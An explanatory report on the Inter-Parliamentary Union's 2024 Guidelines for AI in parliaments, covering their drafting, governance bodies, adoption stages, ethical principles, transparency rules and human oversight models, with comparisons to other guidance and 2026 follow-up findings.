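# The Inter-Parliamentary Union's Guidelines for AI in Parliaments (December 2024)

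## Who wrote the Guidelines, how, and for whom

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) are a handbook of about 170 pages on how parliaments should use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work, such as transcribing debates, matching amendments to bills, sorting letters from the public and searching the archive. The handbook discusses making laws about AI only in passing. Each of its 14 chapters is called a guideline, and the whole document is called the Guidelines.

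The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) is the world organization of national parliaments, with 184 of the world's 189 as members. According to the IPU's *About us*, it began in 1889 as a small group of parliamentarians who wanted to promote peace through dialogue. In late 2018 it set up the Centre for Innovation in Parliament (CIP), through which parliaments share digital practice in regional and thematic hubs, each hosted by a parliament or partner organization. Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, hosts the Parliamentary Data Science Hub, which covers data and AI and led the drafting of the Guidelines.

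### From Brasília to publication

Technical staff in the CIP's network were discussing AI well before anyone proposed a handbook. According to the IPU, Christopher Henry of Canada's House of Commons argued at an online event in October 2023 that AI was arriving at the right time, because stenographers and transcribers had become hard to find, train and keep. Carlo Marchetti of the Italian Senate discussed building prototypes with universities and insisted that parliaments keep full responsibility for the systems they use.

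In March 2024 the CIP followed with an issue brief on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content on request. In it, the CIP encouraged parliaments to experiment in a safe "lab environment" and urged extreme caution about putting generative AI into core legislative systems. Nine months later, the Guidelines repeated both pieces of advice almost word for word, but extended the warning about core systems to all AI, which, taken literally, includes older and better-understood techniques.

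The drafting itself started in April 2024, when the Chamber of Deputies brought experts from several parliaments and the IPU to Brasília to agree on an outline. Menos Fios, an Angolan technology site, reported that IT specialists from Angola's National Assembly attended, that the meeting covered practice in the Brazilian, European, Italian and Norwegian parliaments, and that three working groups would develop a global guide. Staff from all five parliaments later appeared on the list of contributors. In a notice carried by the union's British group, BGIPU, the IPU secretariat promised to publish the Guidelines in November 2024. They came out in December, about eight months after the outline.

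In between, the IPU's member parliaments took their own position on AI. On 17 October 2024, their delegations to the IPU Assembly in Geneva unanimously adopted the resolution *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024). Most of its 25 numbered paragraphs concern law and public policy. They call for legal frameworks for AI, action against deepfake intimate images, disclosure by companies and help for workers affected by automation. Parliaments' own capacity comes up mainly in one paragraph, which asks them to train members and staff, set up specialized bodies and share good practice.

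Martin Chungong, the IPU's Secretary General until mid-2026, writes in his foreword that the Guidelines build on this resolution. They do so only loosely, because the resolution gave the staff's project political backing more than content. The outline was already six months old when the Assembly voted, and the resolution contains almost nothing on how a parliament should choose or run an AI system.

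### The contributors and reviewers

Three people edited the text: Patricia Gomes Rêgo de Almeida of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, Ludovic Delépine of the European Parliament, and Andy Williamson of the CIP. They are also among the 26 listed contributors. The other 23 all work for national parliaments.

Brazil's Chamber supplied the largest group, six people including Rêgo de Almeida. Italy and Spain supplied three contributors each; Angola, Canada, Chile, the Netherlands and Norway two each; and Austria and South Africa one each. With Delépine, that makes twelve people from European institutions, ten from the Americas and three from Africa. Nobody on the list works for a parliament in Asia or the Pacific, or for the parliaments of the United States, Britain, France or Germany.

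The IPU wants the Guidelines to serve parliaments of every size and level of digital skill, but most of the drafters came from the more experienced parliaments. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) describes the Parliamentary Data Science Hub as "a group of advanced parliaments". Brazil's Chamber had worked with AI since 2013. Its Director General, Celso de Barros Correia Neto, writes in his foreword that he hopes the Guidelines will narrow the technological gap between parliaments. Three contributors from two African parliaments are a thin basis for understanding the situation of parliaments with less technology.

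The contributors are also staff, and elected members are one of the audiences they write for. This is probably why the guidance is firmer on systems than on politics. For example, the guideline on risks says that AI in a parliament needs support across party lines and that the parties will have to negotiate and compromise, but the checklist that follows has no step for getting them to do so.

The Guidelines name five reviewers. Three are the editors, and the other two, Andy Richardson and Avinash Bikha, work for the CIP. Every named reviewer therefore belonged to the IPU, Brazil's Chamber or the European Parliament. The experience of people who run such systems is the best reason to read the advice, and the lack of outside reviewers does not make it wrong. But no outsider on the list could ask whether practices developed in Brasília or Brussels suit a small legislature. Nor was any named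 reviewer well placed to question the passages about the CIP itself. The guideline on cooperation between parliaments describes the CIP as "a crucial facilitator and coordinator", and the first action it recommends is to join the CIP's networks.

### What the document contains

The 14 guidelines fall into three groups, which move from general orientation to technical work.

| Group | Guidelines | Pages |
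|---|---|---|
| Key concepts | The role of AI in parliaments; risks and challenges; alignment with national and international frameworks; cooperation between parliaments | 18 |
| Strategy | Steps towards governing AI; general risks and forms of bias; ethical principles; how to bring in AI applications; training in data literacy and AI literacy | 74 |
| Planning and implementation | Project portfolio management; data governance; security management; risk management; systems development | 68 |

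Nine of the guidelines have shorter sub-guidelines, 31 in total. Eight of the sub-guidelines each cover one ethical principle, and another describes STEP, a four-stage model for adopting AI.

The Guidelines are written for three kinds of reader. Members of parliament get an overview of what AI can and cannot do. Senior managers get advice on policies, governing bodies and oversight. Staff who work on AI projects get detailed guidance on choosing uses, managing projects and controlling risks. The guidelines in the first group are short and mostly end in checklists or lists of actions, so a busy clerk or committee chair could get the main points from the first 28 pages.

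A separate set of use cases, which parliaments supplied from their own experience, accompanies the Guidelines. The IPU explained at the launch that a use case describes how a system should work, and that a parliament can plan, build and measure a project against it. The use cases cover drafting bills and amendments, producing verbatim reports and subtitles, analysing large volumes of public submissions, and cybersecurity.

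The introduction condenses the advice into six headline recommendations:

- Begin with small pilot projects, to gain experience.
- Choose uses with clear benefits and manageable risks.
- Keep AI systems under robust human oversight.
- Give priority to transparency and accountability.
- Invest in people's understanding of data and AI across the whole organization.
- Involve a wide range of stakeholders throughout.

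A hospital or a tax office could adopt the same six unchanged. The advice specific to parliaments comes later in the Guidelines, and includes setting rules for disclosing AI use in the legislative process and giving everyone in parliament fair access to AI resources.

### Voluntary advice under national law

No parliament has to follow the Guidelines, and each is expected to adapt them to its own culture, resources and working methods. The Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, translate or rewrite the text for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit the IPU and share the result under the same licence. By contrast, the IPU's statutes require member parliaments to report on what they have done to carry out its decisions, including resolutions, and 76% responded in the 2025 round, according to the IPU (2026). The Guidelines are a staff publication and create no comparable duty.

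The Guidelines nonetheless use the word "must" often. Most firmly, they say that parliaments must make sure their use of AI conforms to national laws and regulations. Where those rules conflict with the Guidelines, a parliament adapts the Guidelines. The Guidelines also point out that much of the relevant law does not mention AI, and they list eight fields to check, including data protection, freedom of information, employment, intellectual property and procurement. They describe themselves as a starting point and warn that a parliament may need to go beyond them.

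The Guidelines illustrate how this works in practice with the Italian Chamber of Deputies, which has its own code of conduct for generative AI. The code takes account of principles from a committee of the Chamber, the national plan for digital public administration, a G7 code for advanced AI systems and international guidelines on secure AI development. Parliaments in other countries would draw on a different set of sources.

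The Guidelines offer a reading list of ten international frameworks and standards, including those of the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe. For the European Union, the list includes an early policy document, a European Commission White Paper, but strangely omits the later, binding AI Act. The European Parliament had adopted the Act in March 2024, a month before the Brasília meeting.

### The other guidelines of 2024

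Five months before the IPU published its guidelines, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports democratic institutions abroad, published a handbook called *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024). The foundation presented it as the first of its kind. The two titles differ only by a capital letter, so people who cite "the guidelines for AI in parliaments" may mean either. The IPU knew of the earlier text, since a committee concept note from the IPU (2024) lists it among external resources.

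The Westminster text is the second version of the *Guidelines on the Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which a working group began at a conference in Brasília in April 2023, a year before the IPU's experts met there. The two lists of contributors have no names in common. The Westminster group had 22 members from 16 countries. Eight worked at universities, six at parliaments, and the rest at government bodies, companies and organizations that support democracy. Some were based further east than any of the IPU's experts, in Qatar, Israel and Australia.

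Their method was also more academic. Between September 2023 and April 2024, they drew on existing literature and expert opinion, held a workshop, and compared their drafts with guidelines that ChatGPT had generated.

The Westminster text has 40 short guidelines in six sectors: ethics, artificial general intelligence, privacy and security, governance, system design, and training. Each is about a page long and covers why the guideline matters, whether examples exist, and how a parliament could carry it out. There was little practice to draw on. Five of the ten ethical guidelines cite the same 2020 texts from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly as their example, and two others have no known example. The IPU's chapters are longer and closer to daily work. Security management alone takes 18 pages, with sections on threats, good practice and how to put controls in place. A parliament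 could draft its first page of principles faster with the Westminster text, but it will need the IPU's Guidelines if it has to run a project.

The biggest difference in subject matter is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fitsilis and colleagues describe as technology "generally smarter than humans". They devote a sector of three guidelines to it. The first is that parliaments should use AI to supplement high-level human thinking, not replace it, which is sound advice with or without AGI. Under the second, the designers and developers of parliamentary AGI would undergo ethical assessment and security vetting. The working group admitted that this would be exceptionally hard to carry out and controversial, but kept it to give ethics priority in future development. The third is that parliaments should treat AGI as "a real prospect" and could set up a dedicated task force.

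The group was plainly inconsistent, because its executive summary calls the same prospect improbable. The guideline's judgement has held up better. The IPU's document has no chapter on AGI. The closest its opening chapters come is to suggest that parliaments hold joint foresight exercises on how AI may develop.

### What the IPU has done since

Most of the IPU's political work on AI since 2024 has concerned policy for society at large. The *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), from an IPU conference of more than 200 parliamentarians and staff, makes 13 recommendations, only a handful of which deal with AI inside parliament. On 18 April 2026 the IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), after a debate mainly about AI-generated intimate images made without consent. Three of the motion's four calls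 to parliaments are about AI policy and international cooperation. The fourth, on building capacity, includes a request that they use AI tools responsibly in their own institutions.

The CIP has remained responsible for guidance on parliaments' own use of AI. *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments* (Williamson, 2025) provides a six-level scale for parliaments to judge their progress, to be used alongside the Guidelines. Its contributors included parliaments that had no part in the Guidelines, such as those of Bahrain, Zambia and the United Kingdom. One aim of the Parliamentary Data Science Hub's meeting in Rome in May 2026 was to update its shared guidelines. In its summary of that meeting, dated 1 July 2026, the IPU still directs parliaments to the Guidelines.

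## Strategy, governing bodies and adoption in stages

The Guidelines suggest that a parliament first choose a body to govern AI, then write a policy and a code of ethics, agree on a strategy, train its people, and try AI in small pilot projects before relying on it.

### The governing body

The IPU's drafters do not treat AI as a matter for the IT department alone. They want a parliament to begin with a team from its executive board, its legal and IT departments, and its business units, meaning the offices that do its everyday work, such as committee secretariats. The team can add AI to the duties of an existing board or create a new board for it. The drafters see merit in both, and the duties are the same either way:

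- Approve the AI policy and strategy, and monitor them.
- Oversee the writing of a code of ethics.
- Manage the budget for AI research and development.
- Supervise AI projects from start to finish.
- Deal with ethical issues as they come up.
- Monitor each system throughout its life, and define the criteria for retiring it.

A parliament is better off setting the criteria for retiring an AI system before launch, because once the system is running, the people who chose it have a reason to keep it.

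The parliament also needs an ethics committee, either a new one or an existing data committee with a wider remit. The Guidelines call on the governing body to address ethical issues and the committee to manage the ethical challenges peculiar to AI, but they do not specify whether the committee can stop a project or only advise against it.

The Guidelines for AI in Parliaments give elected members a small role in governing AI. The Guidelines list twelve governance tasks, from approving the budget to handling communications, and match each to an office. These offices include senior leadership, lawyers, trainers and the finance department, but not members as such. The advice on policy mentions members mainly as people to inform.

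The gap remained two years later. Rey (2026), a political scientist at the University of Lisbon, writes in *Governance, Data, Technology* that the IPU's latest survey of digital technology in parliaments, the *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, mostly makes staff responsible for AI. She quotes the report's statement that accountability "remains largely unaddressed". Rey would let IT teams decide on infrastructure and the administration decide on tools for its own work. Members would take part in decisions about AI for legislative research, drafting bills and communicating with voters, because those tools affect members' work. This division is better than the one in the Guidelines, and a parliament could adopt it without creating another board.

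### The policy, and the advice against bans

The governing body's first big task is an AI governance policy, which sets the parliament's internal rules on who may use AI, for what, and with whose approval. A working group writes the policy. The IPU advises that it set out the conditions for using AI, the areas where the parliament prohibits it, and the applications that need approval first. It should also cover legal compliance, data protection and whether to build or buy systems. A separate code of ethics states the parliament's values and illustrates them with real examples.

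The Guidelines recommend clear rules, precautions and controlled experiments for generative AI. They advise against outright bans, which might push people to use it on personal devices without permission. A clerk with a deadline would still find a chatbot useful under a ban, and could use one on a phone. The parliament would then no longer know what material staff had sent outside it or which texts AI had helped to write.

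The advice still allows narrower prohibitions. A parliament could forbid staff from putting unpublished committee papers into a public chatbot but let them use the same chatbot to shorten a press release.

The Guidelines predicted this in 2024 without giving evidence. Some evidence came from the Parliamentary Data Science Hub's meeting in Rome in May 2026, where senior officials from 23 parliaments compared experiences. The IPU's summary reports that much AI use in parliaments is informal and undeclared, and that adoption is moving faster than governance. Participants described shadow AI (staff or members using AI tools without the institution's approval or supervision) as widespread and growing. They concluded that prohibition alone rarely works and that parliaments should offer approved tools, with guidelines, training and support.

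One institution built a library of approved connections that let unofficial tools reach AI services it had tested. Staff kept the tools they liked, and the institution regained some control over what those tools connected to.

Members are harder to reach this way. Some had bought AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract or data agreement that their parliament had made. Several parliaments became responsible for purchases they had not expected to manage.

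The Guidelines list shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, among the risks. Participants in Rome also read it as a sign that official tools did not meet people's needs. In its short article, the IPU describes shadow AI more as a signal than as a problem to stamp out. In its full summary, the IPU says more cautiously that widespread shadow AI "can suggest" unmet needs and can be useful for experiments, but that "care is required". The summary is the better guide. People may also use an unapproved tool because they already know it or because nobody will check the result, and a better official tool would not fix the lack of checking.

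The Rome findings support the advice against bans, but they come from officials' accounts of their own institutions, and the summary reports no comparison of parliaments with and without bans. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, which draws on a survey of 60 economies, describes a similar pattern in governments, with informal use and growing risks from shadow AI as access outpaces official guidance.

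### How many parliaments already use AI

At the time of the Rome meeting, the IPU said that 88% of parliaments reported using AI, a preliminary figure from the survey for the *World e-Parliament Report 2026*. According to the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page, the finished report came out in November 2026 and covers 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, plus two supranational parliaments.

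The 88% figure is probably too high for the world. The survey covers fewer than half of all countries with a parliament, and parliaments with an interest in technology are more likely to respond. The figure also doesn't show how extensively parliaments use AI, since a parliament with one transcription program and a parliament with a dozen systems could both count as "using AI". The IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports that when organizers polled participants at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, none claimed to have reached an advanced stage in using AI.

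Even so, most of the parliaments that answered can no longer follow the Guidelines' order from the beginning, because adoption was already under way when the Guidelines were written. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024*, published two months earlier, had recorded a significant increase in the use of AI. Many parliaments now have to write rules for tools they already use.

### How strictly to follow the order

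The Guidelines are inconsistent about the order of steps. Different chapters use "first step" for five different things: finding out where AI could help, creating a safe environment for experiments, setting up a governance structure, assembling a team, and making the case for AI. Some of these are first steps only within their own chapter, but a manager looking for a starting point could reasonably pick any of them.

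The 2026 report is stricter, recommending governance first, then data, then technology. At its launch conference in Brussels, Unathi Thosago, who heads IT at South Africa's parliament, objected that a parliament should advance all three together so that none lags. Rey agrees with Thosago because AI can digitize old records and label bills consistently. A parliament that waits for good data before using AI therefore gives up one of the quickest ways to get it.

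In one programme at the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, managers learned that hands-on experience, exchanges between colleagues and records of real applications were "far more effective" than a strategy imposed from above, according to Albin (2026).

A parliament still needs a few rules before anyone experiments with AI, on which tools staff may use, what material they must keep out of them, and whom to ask. A long strategy can wait until the parliament has learned from its first pilots, and will probably be better for it.

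### The strategy

The Guidelines describe an AI strategy as a plan for the whole institution, written in language that senior leaders already use. It sets parliamentary goals that depend on AI, and it can stand alone or form part of the parliament's general strategy. The IPU suggests five components, which the table applies to a hypothetical committee that receives several thousand written submissions from the public and is considering software to group them by theme.

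| Component | What it contains | For the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | What the parliament needs AI for | Members learn what the public has told them before they decide |
| Goals | Measurable results | Members get an overview within two weeks of the deadline |
| Actions | Projects that serve one or more goals | Test the software; train the clerks |
| Key performance indicators | Measures of progress, often with a target | Days until the overview is ready; share of submissions that clerks have to regroup |
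| Risks | The main dangers of using AI badly | Unusual submissions vanish into large groups |

The Guidelines weaken the scheme by also allowing goals that consist of "improving or driving AI adoption". A parliament could meet such a goal by installing software that nobody needs. The committee's goal is better because the software has to save time to count as a success, and the committee could drop the software and still pursue the goal by hiring temporary staff.

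### Choosing the first projects

The Guidelines advise parliaments to choose AI projects that meet a specific need, support the parliament's objectives, and have clear benefits and manageable risks. They also recommend that first pilots be small, with clear aims, measurable results and a high likelihood of success.

The submissions software passes most of these tests. It meets a real need, because digital channels let more people write to committees and staff have to make sense of more text. The Guidelines describe AI as potentially "highly effective" at finding themes and grouping submissions, and BGIPU reported that parliaments have supplied a use case on this task. The committee can measure the time the software saves, and it can keep the pilot small by starting with one finished inquiry whose submissions clerks have already sorted by hand. This would suit the "lab environment" that the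 Guidelines recommend, since a mistake could not affect a live inquiry.

Risk is the hardest test. Suppose 3,000 people send nearly identical letters and one engineer explains why the proposal would not work. Software that looks for common themes will easily find the 3,000 letters but may put the engineer's in a miscellaneous category. The Guidelines warn that AI can underrepresent minority views, and in a committee inquiry the minority view is sometimes the important one. The pilot should therefore count both the submissions the software puts in the wrong group and the important but unusual ones it misses.

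The Guidelines do not help the committee decide how many projects are too many, because the criteria have no weights or thresholds. A project with large benefits and moderate risks might rank above or below one with small benefits and almost no risk. This matters more as the list of ideas grows. Albin reports that the Bundestag's "AI in Parliament" initiative, which ran from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, identified about 180 possible uses. Most of them could pass a test such as "clear benefits", and a governing body would still have to rank them.

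Each governing body should set its own weights before it sees the proposals, and set a pass mark for each pilot before the pilot starts. Otherwise its decisions are likely to favour the most enthusiastic department. The weights should vary between parliaments, since a legislature with three official languages has good reason to value translation more highly than others do.

The Guidelines also give partly conflicting advice on pilots. They accept that some pilots will fail and want parliaments to learn from them. But they also recommend choosing projects that will probably succeed, highlighting quick wins and publicizing early successes. A parliament that does all this will gain confidence in AI faster than it learns about it. The Guidelines do mention publicizing lessons learned as well, and parliaments should take that part seriously. One stated aim of the Rome meeting was to discuss obstacles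 and failures honestly.

### The four stages of STEP

The letters of STEP, the Guidelines' adoption model, stand for segmentation, transition, education and performance evaluation.

Segmentation sorts tasks into those AI should not do, those it can assist with and those it can automate. The important choice is how finely to divide the work. "Handling submissions" is too broad to fall into any one group, but its parts are easier to place:

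- **AI should not do:** decide how much weight an argument deserves, or what the committee concludes.
- **AI can assist:** propose themes, put submissions into groups, and point out those that fit nowhere.
- **AI can automate:** record the date of arrival and find exact duplicates.

Grouping belongs in the middle category, with a clerk checking the result, because the choice of themes already shapes what members notice.

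Transition concerns the staff whose tasks change. The committee's clerks would spend less time sorting submissions and more time checking the software's groups and reading the submissions it could not place. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the IPU calls for a plan, including retraining, for changes in roles and possible job losses.

Reading hundreds of submissions is tedious, but junior clerks learn the subject and the committee's habits by doing it. Participants in Rome said more generally that AI is taking over tasks through which new staff used to learn about the institution and its procedures. The IPU concludes that parliaments will need new ways to pass that knowledge on. The committee could have new clerks sort the submissions to one small inquiry by hand each year, which would also give it fresh material for testing the software.

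For education, the clerks would learn how the software forms its groups and where it tends to go wrong. For performance evaluation, a clerk could regularly sort a sample without seeing the software's answer, then compare the two results. The committee should judge the clerks and the software together, because clerks who are rewarded only for speed will stop checking the software's work.

Sorting tasks one by one works less well for AI agents than for tools that respond to a single request, because an agent carries out a chain of tasks without a person intervening at each stage. According to the IPU, participants in Rome concluded that a parliament should redesign the whole process before it introduces an agent, since an agent is likely to amplify existing weaknesses. If the committee's software also wrote the summary and sent it to members, the clerks could lose the step where they were supposed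 to check the groups, even if each task had looked harmless on its own.

### Training

The training plan puts data literacy (the ability to read, judge and use data) before AI literacy (an understanding of what AI can and cannot do). This order makes sense because a manager who cannot tell whether a set of submissions represents the public will not notice when software produces a false conclusion from it.

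Members, managers and technical staff need to learn different things. In the submissions example, a member should know that the themes are the software's approximation and should ask how many submissions fitted none of them. A manager has to judge whether the benefit justifies the cost and decide who answers for mistakes. Technical staff have to test the system and notice when its results get worse.

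None of the three groups needs a course in machine learning to begin. AI literacy "doesn't require understanding complex algorithms", according to a notice for a CIP webinar from AGORA, an online portal on parliamentary development. People need to distinguish what AI can do from marketing claims, and to recognize bias and hallucinations (false statements that AI presents as fact).

Many parliaments already use AI, so staff who use a chatbot need an hour of training on its typical errors now, rather than waiting for a full programme in data literacy. They may learn much of the rest from colleagues. The Rome participants, like Albin, found that sharing experience worked better than instruction from above. They also thought that parliaments often overlook managers, who have to promote AI to their staff while calming fears about it.

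### Whether a small parliament could staff this

The Guidelines assign twelve governance tasks to eleven offices, including a risk management team, a compliance team and a project management office. Many small parliaments have none of these three. The Guidelines acknowledge that some of the roles may not exist in smaller or poorer legislatures, and suggest giving an existing board responsibility for AI, turning the data committee into an ethics committee, spreading daily duties across existing offices, and sharing work with other parliaments.

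An existing board can take on AI in one meeting, but its members still need time and knowledge. The IPU's *Key points for senior parliamentary managers* makes managers responsible for adequate resources but does not specify how many people or how much money that means. In Rome, participants named lack of capacity as the main barrier, ahead of lack of money, particularly for smaller and developing countries. Only a few parliaments had created dedicated AI posts, and the least digitally mature had almost no AI governance.

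The Rome meeting also produced a more manageable list than the one in the Guidelines. According to the IPU, naming five functions was helpful: a decision maker with authority over AI, a coordinator across the institution, a product owner for each system, an enabler who gives front-line staff what they need, and the user. Each function needs an owner, but none requires a new job. A parliament with 40 staff could not fill eleven offices, but it could cover these five functions by having some people hold two.

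The National Assembly of Mauritius, a country of about 1.3 million people, adopted a governance framework before it deployed any AI, then built a generative AI portal that runs on its own data. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) presents the portal as an early example of AI designed around a parliament's own records. The case shows that a small legislature can follow the recommended order, though a single case cannot show how many others could.

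Sharing work is the more promising part of the drafters' reply. IPU's *Inter-parliamentary cooperation for AI*, the web version of the relevant guideline, suggests joint training, expert exchanges, shared pilots and audits, and open-source tools that any parliament could use. Its example is an AI assistant for drafting legislation, which many parliaments need and few could build alone. Parliaments already have a common data standard, Akoma Ntoso, so technical cooperation is realistic.

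The guideline does not specify who would pay for a shared tool, maintain it or be responsible for its errors. These questions matter most to parliaments that could not take over the tool if its makers lost interest. As of May 2026, the IPU still listed sharing and reusing jointly developed solutions as a theme for future work.

Parliaments have made more progress in exchanging advice, but a parliament has to belong to the right network to take part. In March 2026 the Parliamentary Data Science Hub planned a members-only webinar on writing AI policies, with speakers from Austria, Brazil, Canada and Italy (IPU, 2026). The Guidelines' advice to join the CIP's networks is partly self-promotion, but for a small parliament, joining is probably the cheapest way to get help from people who have already written a policy.

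## Ethical principles, bias and human responsibility

The IPU offers eight principles as a model for a parliament's code of ethics. They cover an AI system from planning to retirement. A parliament can adopt them unchanged or adapt a framework it already has.

### The eight principles

Seven of the eight ethical principles correspond closely to the requirements in the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission.

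| IPU principle | What it asks for | EU requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Systems respect privacy rights and data protection | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | People can understand when and how AI affects them | Transparency |
| Accountability | Someone is identifiably responsible for each phase of a system's life | Accountability |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Systems are inclusive and accessible, and do not discriminate unfairly | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
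| Robustness and safety | Systems reliably do what they are for | Technical robustness and safety |
| Human autonomy and oversight | People stay free to express opinions and make decisions | Human agency and oversight |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Systems benefit society and the environment | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Intellectual property | Systems respect intellectual property rights | None |

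Some of the wording matches too. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which endorsed the experts' list, calls for AI systems to be enablers of a "flourishing and equitable society". The IPU uses the same phrase, but with parliaments as the enablers. The IPU's reading list of international frameworks omits the experts' guidelines, which is a pity because the experts also produced a checklist in 2020 that organizations can use to assess their own systems.

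The IPU had good reason to add intellectual property. Generative AI tools can reproduce copyrighted text, and they were not yet in wide use when the experts wrote.

The IPU did not carry over a useful warning from the European Commission, which acknowledged that its own requirements often conflict and asked organizations to deal with the trade-offs methodically and account for them. The IPU writes that its principles "work together", but its advice sometimes conflicts. For transparency, it recommends storing data continuously so that auditors can check a system, but to protect privacy it also recommends keeping only essential data about citizens. A parliament that stores every question people put to its chatbot can audit the chatbot thoroughly, but it also creates a record of their political worries. The code of ethics should settle such conflicts in advance, for example by setting a date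 for deleting the questions.

In a summary for members of parliament, the IPU cuts the eight principles to five: human oversight, transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness.

### Transparency, labels and explanations

The IPU divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means people can use documents and other records to follow a system from when its purpose is defined to when it is retired. Explainability means people can "understand and trust" each decision, recommendation or prediction. Communication means telling users how a system works and what its limits are. Any AI system that interacts with people must also identify itself as AI.

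Generative AI has extra rules. In the transparency chapter of the IPU's *Ethical principles*, the IPU advises parliaments to:

- Label documents that AI helped to write, naming the tool and version.
- Set clear rules on when people may use AI to create documents.
- Document AI processes from design to deployment.
- Give priority to commercial tools that are in line with human rights frameworks.
- Justify and record any use of personal or third-party data.
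- Make clear when an output is probabilistic rather than factual.

Naming the version of an AI tool is useful because the tool's behaviour can change from one version to the next. An auditor who finds an error can look for similar ones in other documents from the same version. But the IPU does not specify how much AI help a document can have before it needs a label. If correcting a comma counts, almost every document will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. Readers also need to know what the AI did and who checked it. For example, a label could state that a named tool summarized 40 submissions and that the committee clerk compared the summary with the originals.

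The rule on creating documents leaves the content to each parliament and does not suggest any types of document that AI should not write. A ruling by the presiding officer would be a good candidate for exclusion, since its authority comes from the person who makes it.

The rule that probabilistic outputs need a warning is confused. A language model generates all its sentences by probability, including the true ones, so the warning would apply to everything it writes. The rule makes more sense if the warning applies only to estimates, such as a forecast of what a bill will cost. Records, such as the count of members who voted for the bill, need to be correct.

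The IPU's strictest rule on transparency, in *Risks and challenges for parliaments*, is that all AI outputs "must be explainable" and that experts must be able to validate them. Yet the IPU concedes in its transparency chapter that explainability falls as systems become more complex, and that even simple systems become harder to explain as developers add functions. Large language models are among the most complex systems in use, and nobody can fully explain why one of them produced a particular sentence. Read literally, the rule would keep generative AI out of parliaments, even for the summaries and records of debates that the IPU suggests as early experiments in the same passage. The European Commission asked more cautiously for explanations "to the extent possible", adapted to the people who need them.

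A parliament can make the rule workable by asking whether a person can check the output. A clerk can compare a transcript with the recording, or a summary with the report, without knowing how the software works. Predictions, such as the effect of a tax bill on poor households, can't be checked this way because there is no original to compare them with. For these, a parliament should insist on knowing the data and assumptions, and may do better with a simple model that its economists can inspect than with a slightly more accurate but opaque one.

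The IPU also recommends adopting a standardized method "such as Explainable AI (XAI)". XAI is a research field with many competing techniques, so a parliament would still have to choose among them.

### Accountability and audits

An AI system cannot answer for its actions, so the IPU wants people to be accountable for every decision about it. The IPU bases accountability on risk management and auditability, meaning that an auditor can reconstruct how people planned, built, used and maintained the system. Parliaments should identify everyone the system affects, carry out internal audits, train staff to deal with outside auditors, and decide which systems need a certificate of trustworthiness, though the chapter does not name a certification scheme.

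The chapter also does not explain how to divide responsibility when several people contribute to an error. Suppose an AI summary of a bill's file leaves out the strongest objection, and a member votes without knowing about it. The supplier built the model, the IT department set it up, a clerk approved the summary and the member relied on it, so each can blame someone else. The Guidelines' general demand for "clear accountability" would not settle who is responsible. Rey noted that the IPU's own survey still found accountability largely unaddressed in 2026.

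The simplest solution is to make one named person responsible for the content of each document, whatever tools that person used, and another responsible for maintaining the system. In the IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025), which accompanies the Guidelines, Chile's Chamber of Deputies lists "Blaming of the tool for the content it generates" among the potential challenges of its drafting assistant.

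The IPU's guidelines give little attention to the people an AI system harms. The European Commission wanted accessible ways to obtain redress, but the IPU's chapter on accountability has no equivalent. If software misfiles a petition, the petitioner should be able to ask a person to review it. The Commission also argued that making audit reports available helps people trust the technology. The IPU discusses preparing for audits but not publishing the results, which is a strange omission given that parliaments publish most of what they do.

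### Human oversight

The IPU describes three models of oversight. With human-in-the-loop oversight, a person mediates every decision the system makes. With human-on-the-loop oversight, people can intervene during development and monitor the system once it is running. Human-in-command oversight also covers the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can include asking the public for feedback.

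Involving a person in every decision gives the most control, but the IPU accepts that this is not always feasible or desirable, particularly for systems that work fast or process large volumes of data. Italy's Chamber of Deputies, for example, contributed a use case for subtitling its sittings in real time. Nobody can approve each line before viewers see it, but a supervisor can watch the subtitles and switch them off if they go wrong. A draft amendment is less urgent, so there is time for someone to read it first.

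The IPU wants parliaments to choose the type of oversight based on a system's risks. The European Commission added a rule of thumb that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people have less oversight of it. Under this rule, the subtitling software would need more testing before launch than software where a clerk reads every output.

The IPU's definitions of the three models closely follow the Commission's, except that its definition of human-in-command omits the power to decide when and how to use a system, to override its decisions, and not to use it at all in a particular situation. Without this power, human-in-command is mostly a wider form of monitoring.

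The Guidelines recommend that a parliament set measurable criteria for an AI system's acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, test the system against them, and name in its AI policy a position or body with the authority to withdraw a system that cannot meet them. This is one of the best provisions in the Guidelines, because it gives somebody a clear right to reject a system. But it applies only to systems that fail. A committee examining a bill on AI companies might reasonably decide not to use a tool from one of those companies, even if the tool meets every criterion. The parliament's policy should allow for this.

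All three models also depend on people noticing mistakes. The IPU's list of cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgement) begins with automation bias, the tendency to value an algorithm's conclusions above human analysis. Its example is drivers who follow satellite navigation to the wrong place. Yet the chapter on oversight never mentions automation bias. For generative AI, it recommends training, a channel for feedback and more frequent checks. More frequent checks could make the problem worse if the same people have to do them with no extra time.

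In older testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, a witness used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which a person looks at a decision for three to five seconds. The witness argued that human intervention is meaningful only when people have enough time, training and support to understand what they are deciding.

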